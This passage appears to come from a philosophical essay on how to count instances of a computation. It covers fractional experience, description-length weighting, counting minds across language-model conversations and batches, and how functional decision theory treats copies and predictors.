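Bostrom also considers an insulator that lets each signal cross with probability P. At P = 1 the wires work as one computer, and at P = 0 they work as two. For values in between, he asks whether there could be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

The same question arises with a single computer whose parts are unreliable. Bostrom imagines a computer whose logic gates sometimes fail but which, by luck, completes a whole run correctly. He distinguishes several ways this could happen. If each gate has a reliable core that a chance device can switch off, and no core was switched off during the run, the computer ran the program. If some were off and the random outputs happened to be right, it only mimicked the program. But a gate might have no reliable core, and its output might be purely a matter of chance, with a 99% probability of being right.

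We can then line up computers from one with perfectly reliable gates, which runs the program, to one whose gates give outputs unrelated to their inputs, which doesn't. Bostrom finds it implausible that an infinitesimal change in reliability would remove the entire experience. He also rejects the idea that parts of the experience drop out, since every part depends on equally unreliable gates. He proposes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so that a system might have 0.85 of a mind. If the experience is pain, it would feel no milder to its subject, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

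Bostrom uses this against Chalmers's argument about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Chalmers thinks that if the person's experiences gradually faded, the person would be rational yet strangely wrong about them, because their reports would stay the same. Bostrom answers that the experiences could fade in quantity without changing in quality, so the person would have nothing to notice.

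Bostrom doesn't give a formula for the quantity of experience, but it would have to depend on the reliability of each operation rather than the probability that the whole run goes right. At 99% reliability per operation, that probability is about 0.96 for four operations but about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ for a million, so by that measure a long experience would hardly exist even on fairly good hardware. There are many ways to average the reliability of the operations. One can also deny that gradual physical change implies gradual change in experience. A man who loses his hair strand by strand never has 0.85 of a bald head, and it may just be vague whether he is bald. Bostrom allows that implementation may be indeterminate in the same way, and suggests that fractions would then be a useful refinement of our concept of a mind.

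### Weighting instances by their descriptions

Another approach gives each instance a weight that depends on how briefly someone could describe where it is. Wei Dai, Hal Finney and others developed it in mailing-list discussions under the name UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". For an experience m, described as a string of bits,

weight(m) = the sum, over all programs p that output m, of 2^(−length of p)

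where the length is in bits. This is the chance of producing m by feeding coin tosses to a computer as its program, so each additional bit halves a program's contribution.

A program can produce an observer's experience by computing the history of the universe from its laws, going to a certain place and time, and translating what is there into m. The part that computes the universe is the same for everyone in it. To compare instances, we therefore need only the length of the address and the length of the translation rule, which is a mapping of the kind that triviality arguments exploit. With invented lengths, a comparison might look like this:

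| Instance | Address | Translation rule | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 40 bits | 10 bits | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Two such chips together | 40 bits each | 10 bits | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| One chip with wires twice as thick | 39 bits | 10 bits | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| A rock with five labelled temperatures | 40 bits | 20 bits | 2⁻⁶⁰ |

The rock has five labels of two bits each, so it needs ten more bits than the chip and gets about a thousandth of the chip's weight. The gap grows with the length of the run, as it does on Millhouse's measure. Over 1,000 ticks with unpredictable inputs, the labels would need at least about 1,000 bits, and the chip's weight would be around 10³⁰⁰ times the rock's.

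Thick wires get more weight because any address within the wire works. If we split the thick chip into two thin ones, the total weight stays at 2⁻⁴⁹ throughout, so an Ebborian's division adds no weight and has no critical moment. The overlap problem also becomes harmless. A program that specifies a brain minus one of its roughly 86 billion neurons needs 37 extra bits to identify the missing neuron. All 86 billion variants together therefore add less than the intact brain's weight, and those missing more neurons add less still.

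A drawback of this view is that a computer's weight depends on the thickness of its wires. A computer with wires 1,000 times as thick has about 1,000 times the weight, although it runs the same program in the same way. If weight measures how much an experience matters, thickening the wires of a computer in pain is as bad as building hundreds of copies of it. Many people will find that harder to accept than a sharp boundary at the insulation.

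The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in, and there is no mathematical reason to treat one language as correct. A programmer can translate between two languages by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant. But a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. This hardly matters for the rock, because its disadvantage grows with every tick until it exceeds any constant. For two computers in different cities, however, the program lengths may differ by only a few bits, and a language whose coordinates start in Tokyo favours the computer in Tokyo.

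Tomasik's weighting on Reducing Suffering has the same dependence, since he measures program length relative to "some description language". But he gives each physical system its own total weight to distribute, so a second chip has as much as the first, wherever it is, while UDASSA has a single total for everything. Both approaches favour short computations. Tomasik's example is a machine that moves from one state to another and stops. Any physical process implements this machine if we call everything before some moment the first state and everything after it the second. He considers accepting that such computations matter more in total than people do, because they are everywhere in physics.

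The physicist Markus Müller uses related mathematics to argue that an observer shouldn't rely on counting copies at all. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines a dying patient who has paid for a computer simulation of himself and asks whether he will wake up in it. The physical facts, which include a patient now and a simulation later, don't settle the question. Müller proposes that probabilities for an observer's next experience follow directly from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly data can be described. He claims that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of random matter, however many of them there are. He also claims that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives in it. Müller accepts that only the patient could check whether he wakes up in the simulation, because the simulated person will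 say that he has woken up whether or not the patient has survived. Even if Müller is right about what an observer should expect, someone deciding whether to copy a brain in pain would still want to know if the copy adds pain.

### One model, many conversations

Companies that run language models already make thousands of near-copies at a time. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights (unrelated to the weights in the last few paragraphs), and a procedure for using them to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write a reply, a server passes the text so far through the model, adds the chosen token and repeats. It usually handles a batch of conversations together so that it can fetch the numbers from memory once for the whole batch.

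Suppose one model runs on 4 servers, which produce a 500-token reply in each of 1,000 conversations. The conversations are processed in batches of 50, so there are 20 batches, and each needs 500 passes through the hardware.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Servers with a copy of the model | 4 |
| Conversations | 1,000 |
| Physical passes (20 × 500) | 10,000 |
| Token computations (1,000 × 500) | 500,000 |

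In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He therefore counts one entity per conversation. The entity stays the same when the hardware changes, just as an online shopping basket remains the same basket when a different server handles the next click. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so his count of 1,000 is a count of conversational partners and not yet of conscious minds.

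The engineering fits this count well. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that each conversation is insulated from the others, and that the model doesn't learn from its users as they talk. Changing a word in one conversation may change its later tokens, but not those of the other 999. No computation happens between turns, so a chatbot that claims to think often about human history can't have been doing so while it waited for the user. Each conversation is like a chip that someone keeps pausing, which, as we have seen, still counts as one run.

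Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics and largely avoids the more interesting question of what we are interacting with, which would have to include experience. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and would count zero minds. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe his view as follows: several models may help produce the character that a user talks to, and distributing the processing this way rules out a single lasting mind. Keeling and Street defend the opposite view. Distribution alone seems a weak reason for a computationalist to answer zero, because a run that moves between chips is still one run if each state depends on the last.

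Batches are harder to deal with than moves. A small version is a chip with two pairs of memory cells and a single XOR gate that serves the pairs in turn. Changing y in one pair doesn't affect the other, so there are two runs by the test of separate change. But they share the gate, and if it breaks, both go wrong. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, Shiller (2025) considers this problem for the clusters of graphics processors that run language models. He supposes that the computation behind one reply would be conscious if it ran alone, and asks what happens when a cluster interweaves it with others. He finds it coherent to hold either that many minds can exist interwoven in one cluster or that at most one can, and he doesn't see how to settle which is right. If each of our servers is a separate cluster, the first position allows up to 1,000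 minds and the second at most four.

Shiller's later paper suggests one reason for the lower number. He defines enbrainment as the degree to which the main parts of an algorithm have dedicated hardware. A human brain has a good deal of it, since the same regions handle vision for a lifetime. A server has very little, because the same processor cores switch rapidly between layers of the model and between conversations, and different parts of one reply may run on different machines. He thinks that some replies to triviality arguments, including Chalmers's demand for separate regions, depend on something like enbrainment, though he doesn't insist that minds need it. Anyone who thinks minds do need it will doubt that any of the 1,000 conversations is a proper candidate for a mind.

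If an individual also has to keep the same hardware, a conversation that changes machines contains more than one individual, and the total rises above 1,000. It would reach 500,000 only if every token made a new individual. Each token's calculation uses the results of earlier ones, just as each state of the two-bit machine depends on the one before, and nobody treats the five states of its run as five runs. This is a reason not to choose 500,000 on the grounds that no experience can outlast the calculation of a single token. Counting the 10,000 passes is useful for working out the electricity bill, but as a count of computations it groups 50 unrelated conversations into one unit merely because the server handled them together.

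Duplication and Unification give different counts for the 1,000 conversations if some are identical. Suppose 100 users send the same question and the model always chooses the most probable token, so all 100 replies match. Duplication, which is Bostrom's view, gives 100 runs, and Unification gives one. The server can save work by processing the shared question once and reusing the result for all 100 replies. Then there is a single run up to the end of the question, and the number after that depends on whether the server computes the replies separately.

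Even a count of conversations depends on whether we include the ones that are waiting. If each server works on one batch at a time, only 200 of the 1,000 conversations are active at any moment. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates how many digital minds could be active at once. Its intermediate cases range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions by 2030, and from millions to tens of billions by 2050. The ranges are so wide partly because the estimates use different benchmarks for the computing power one mind needs, from a small language model to a whole human brain. Many more minds could exist than are active at once, since most persistent AI systems might need to run only occasionally.

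## Instances of an agent's algorithm in decision theory

An agent with copies may have to decide whether she is choosing for herself alone or for all of them. Suppose she and her twin sit in separate rooms and reason exactly alike. Each can cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, the agent gains $1,000 by defecting. But if she defects for that reason, so does her twin, and each gets $999,000 less than if both had cooperated.

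Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory on which the agent should cooperate. On this theory, she should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would be best, given that her twin computes the same function. In Peirce's terms, she chooses the type of her action and not just one token of it.

### The formula

Functional decision theory has two older rivals. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, and causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. If V is the value of the outcome and E stands for expected value, each theory picks the action a that makes one of these quantities largest:

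- Evidential: E(V | Act = a)
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a))
- Functional: E(V | do(F = a))

where F is the output of the agent's decision function.

The evidential formula uses every correlation between the action and the rest of the world. The do operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised, sets one variable in a graph to a value, updates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. Causal decision theory intervenes on the physical action, while functional decision theory intervenes on F, which changes the action and anything else that depends on F.

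A function's output depends on its input, so the full formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed, and argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes the following quantity largest". The FDT(P, G, x) on the right is the name of a variable in the agent's model, so she can use the formula before she knows the answer.

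### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-box") or only box B ("one-box"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, her predictions are right 99% of the time.

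A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If box B is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor's accuracy is p, the expected payoffs are

one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

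Functional decision theory gives the same two figures for a different reason. The agent's graph has two paths from F to the payoff:

F → action → payoff

F → prediction → contents of box B → payoff

When she sets F to "one-box", the action changes and the probability that box B is full becomes 99%. When she sets F to "two-box", that probability becomes 1%. She thinks the action and the prediction both depend on what her function outputs, not that her action sends a signal into the past.

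The smoking lesion problem has the same correlations but a different graph. A lesion makes people like smoking and gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who uses evidential reasoning, at least in its simplest form, chooses not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. In the functional graph, no arrow leads from F to the lesion or the cancer, so the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon this example, partly because the agent must be ignorant of her own desires, but it makes the difference between the theories easy to see.

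The theory's advice therefore depends on which arrows leave F, and deciding which arrows to draw requires an account of implementation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if their designs differ. If both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, since repainting one would leave the other pink. An agent who leaves her twin out of the graph will defect and lose almost a million dollars, while one who wrongly includes a rock may make sacrifices for effects that her choice doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and they say that how to find it is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

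### Three predictors

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor works. Suppose first that she runs the agent's code on a computer. If the computer meets our test for implementation, it contains an instance of the agent's algorithm, and functional decision theory recommends one-boxing.

The instance must also receive the right input. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions simulated the agent, predicted that the agent would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory absurdly implies that the agent should take the left box, because if the agent's function had that output, the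 left box would almost certainly have been empty. A commenter replies that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the two have different inputs, and the real agent can take the right box. MacAskill's conclusion follows only if both see a bomb.

Suppose the predictor reads the agent's code and proves a theorem about it. For example, the agent's decision might be the two-bit machine's output after a million ticks, starting from (0,0) with a constant input of 0. The predictor could run all million ticks, or she could notice that the machine stays in (0,0) when the input is 0, so the output is always 0. In the second case, she has a description of the machine and a proof about it, but nothing in her office has gone through the million ticks.

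Functional decision theory still recommends one-boxing, if we read it as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They allow the predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and they say she need not implement the agent's function. Her prediction only has to depend on the function's output. If the output had been 1, a competent predictor would not have concluded that it was 0, even though the code on her desk would have been the same. So we can apply the theory without deciding whether a description counts as a run. The entries in a lookup table also depend on the function's output if somebody filled them in by running the agent's code. If somebody filled them in by tossing coins and they happen to match, the table is more like the second pink calculator.

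An agent with more computing power than the predictor may be able to work out the prediction before she chooses, and then treat it as a fixed fact. The researcher Abram Demski, in comments on MacAskill's critique, acknowledges that simple formal versions of the theory fail in such cases.

The third predictor has neither an instance nor a description of the agent's algorithm. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at nationality. If her predictions are right 60% of the time, the evidential expected payoffs are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people are like this, so the theory would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed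 to motivate it.

The advice of evidential decision theory also depends on what the agent knows. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looked at nothing else, she already knows the prediction. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about box B, so she should take both boxes.

| What the predictor does | What she has | Functional advice | Evidential advice |
|---|---|---|---|
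| Runs the agent's code on the same input | An instance | One box | One box |
| Proves a theorem about the code | A description | One box | One box |
| Reads a correlated trait | Neither | Two boxes, on the natural reading | One box, unless the agent knows what the trait predicts |

### Weak dependence

Demski accepts that functional decision theorists might two-box against the third predictor, but suggests that the dependence could be weak rather than absent. For example, 10% of Scots might have read a fairy tale as children that influenced how they and the agent reason about boxes. If the agent's function had a different output, those 10% might choose differently too.

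Dependence is strong enough to make one-boxing better if changing F from "two-box" to "one-box" raises the probability that box B is full by more than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. For a predictor with accuracy p, the probability rises by 2p − 1, which gives the 50.05% threshold again. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box if most Scots one-box, and that the choices of 10% of Scots change with the agent's. The box would be full if her choice moved the share who one-box from 45% to 55%, but moving it from 30% to 40% would make no difference. If she doesn't know the share, she should one-box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that those 10% decide whether most Scots one-box. With these payoffs, allowing for weak dependence would lead to one-boxing quite often.

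This also helps with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a series of cases in which a mindless process like the lesion gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must switch the theory's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing, which he finds implausible. Demski replies that advice always switches suddenly when two options have nearly equal expected value, including in causal decision theory. If dependence comes in degrees, the value of one-boxing can rise smoothly along the series, but this still requires an account of what the degrees measure.

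### A twin with a slightly different program

The same difficulty arises with near-copies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm and recommend cooperating with her. They acknowledge that a full version of the theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms.

We can sometimes work out the dependence from the programs. Suppose the twin has a copy of the agent's decision procedure, but 20% of the time she ignores it and defects. If the agent's output is "cooperate", the twin cooperates 80% of the time and the agent expects $800,000. If the output is "defect", the twin always defects and the agent gets $1,000. So the agent should cooperate. If the twin instead matches the agent's choice with probability m, cooperating is better when m is above 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem.

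The amount of code that two programs share is a poor guide. Suppose the twin's program is an exact copy of the agent's, with one extra instruction at the end that reverses the answer. If the agent cooperates, the twin defects and the agent gets nothing. If the agent defects, the twin cooperates and the agent gets $1,001,000. The functional advice is therefore to defect, even though the programs are almost identical. A difference that never affects the output doesn't change the advice. If we replace XOR with OR in the two-bit machine, the outputs stay the same until x and the input are both 1.

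Instances are harder to identify when we can't point to a shared procedure. The June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing your algorithm's output would change your brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's. The probability that your brother cooperates given that you do is easy to understand, but functional decision theory can't simply use it, because the theory is supposed to ignore mere correlations. The essay concludes that there is no fact about what your brother's algorithm would do, and that the theory therefore gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

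That conclusion is too strong. Although the twin who ignores her copy of the procedure 20% of the time is not an exact copy, her program still determines what she would do if the procedure's output were different. The objection is stronger for two brothers, who presumably share some habits of reasoning, because nobody knows how to separate those habits from the rest of their psychology.

The essay also describes a paradox about someone who is psychologically identical to you until the moment of choice and then defects. If you defect, you seem to be running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. But if you cooperate, the algorithms differ, so you should have defected. The paradox assumes that a single choice determines whether two algorithms are the same. On an account like Chalmers's, sameness depends on how each system would respond to every input. Two deterministic systems with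 the same program, state and input can't give different answers, so if the two of you can choose differently, your programs, states or inputs already differed.

### MacAskill's calculators

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it if the sign has its usual meaning, but if people abroad use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary. If the same is true of the predictor's simulation, the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem is arbitrary too.

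A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* appeals to Chalmers's account of implementation and says that the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. But functional decision theory doesn't need this answer, because both displays depend on the same sum however we read the minus sign. The twin who reverses the agent's answer is a similar case. A predictor might write "two-box" where we would write "one-box", but the agent only needs to know which output leads to a full box. Harder disputes over labels, such as whether a chip computes XOR or OR, also matter less here, because whatever fills the box already responds to some voltages and not others.

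MacAskill's worry about unwanted instances is more serious. Many accounts of implementation allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, changing F would also change the economy, and the agent would have to take that into account when choosing a box. Limits on which mappings count exclude most such cases. But if part of the economy followed all the algorithm's rules and received the agent's inputs, it would be much like a distant twin, and it is less obvious that the agent should ignore it.

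Demski agrees that a good account of dependence should not connect the agent to the economy by accident. He also thinks that anyone with a computational theory of mind needs facts about which computations are running, so the need isn't specific to decision theory. He adds that the dependences could be subjective, as probabilities are for many statisticians. We could then use the theory without a final account of implementation, but two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and get different advice without either having made a mistake.

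### Supposing that a function has another output

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in 2018. *On Functional Decision Theory* focuses on what it means to suppose that F has a different value. If a function outputs "one-box" for a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159.

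In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the agent supposes that her function outputs "two-box" when it doesn't, she can derive that box B is empty and also that it is full. She could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but Schwarz argues that her probabilities would then no longer obey the usual laws. He also asks what she should hold fixed, such as the function's outputs in other problems. If those changed too, she might choose one action here because of the advantages of choosing a different action there.

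Another of Schwarz's examples concerns distant instances. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even when miserable. So if he follows the theory, he has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position would be happier. A functional decision theorist could answer that this compares only people who already exist. But the man does exist, and Schwarz sees no reason for him to choose as if his birth were still undecided.

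Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses this action", which is possible because such agents could exist. This works well for a predictor who has studied the agent, because the predictor would have studied a different person. It works less well for a twin on another planet who came to reason the same way independently. If the agent had been a different kind of person, her twin would presumably have stayed the same, and the reason to cooperate would disappear.

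Demski points to modal updateless decision theory as a formal model that avoids supposing anything impossible. The agent has the source code of her world, which includes her own code wherever it runs. She goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and for each one she looks for a proof that some action leads to it. She takes the first action for which she finds such a proof.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who runs the agent's code, the best conceivable payoff is $1,001,000. If the agent found a proof that two-boxing leads to this payoff, she would two-box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would get only $1,000. The proof's conclusion would be false, so no such proof exists in a sound system. Similar reasoning rules out a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The next-highest payoff is $1,000,000. Box B is full exactly when her code outputs "one-box",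 so she can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and she one-boxes.

The statement "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" is true in elementary logic because the agent doesn't two-box. It doesn't lead her to two-box, because she can't prove it. This answers Schwarz's worry that anything follows from a false supposition, at least within the model.

The model also gives a precise answer to the calculator problem. If the predictor's program uses another notation, the agent can prove how its output relates to her own. But the original version of the theory needs unlimited computing power, and it assumes that somebody has already written the world as a program. If that program described only particles and the laws of physics, the agent would have to prove that some of the particles compute her function. Deciding which physical systems are instances would then be part of the proof. Near-copies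 are also a problem, because the agent may be unable to prove anything useful about a brother who usually, but not always, agrees with her.

### Using only correlations

An agent who follows evidential decision theory needs only the probability that her brother cooperates if she does, so she doesn't have to determine whether he, a lookup table or a rock runs her algorithm. Similar programs are one reason to think that this probability is high, and past behaviour would be another.

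Under an evidential theory, an agent who can prove that she will one-box assigns probability zero to two-boxing, so she can't work out what would be likely if she two-boxed. Demski therefore thinks that evidential theories also need some way to reason about outputs that a program doesn't produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory because it can lead an agent to pay for good news. In one of their examples, a homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying shows that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any.

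One way to avoid this is updateless evidential decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy from the point of view the agent had before the letter came. If 10% of houses have termites, a policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing costs $100,000, so the owner refuses. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, published in July 2026, similarly treats functional decision theory as acting the way one would earlier have committed to act. It separates this idea from the problem of similar but not identical agents, and suggests that combining commitment with evidential reasoning would work.

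*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that functional decision theory would become this updateless theory if it used correlations to decide what depends on F. It would then recommend one-boxing against a predictor who only checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing, which functional decision theory's supporters don't want. An ordinary evidential decision theorist can take a genetic test. Her choice then tells her nothing more about the prediction, so she can take both boxes. The updateless theory evaluates her policy using what she knew before the test, so it may still recommend taking one box after she learns the result.
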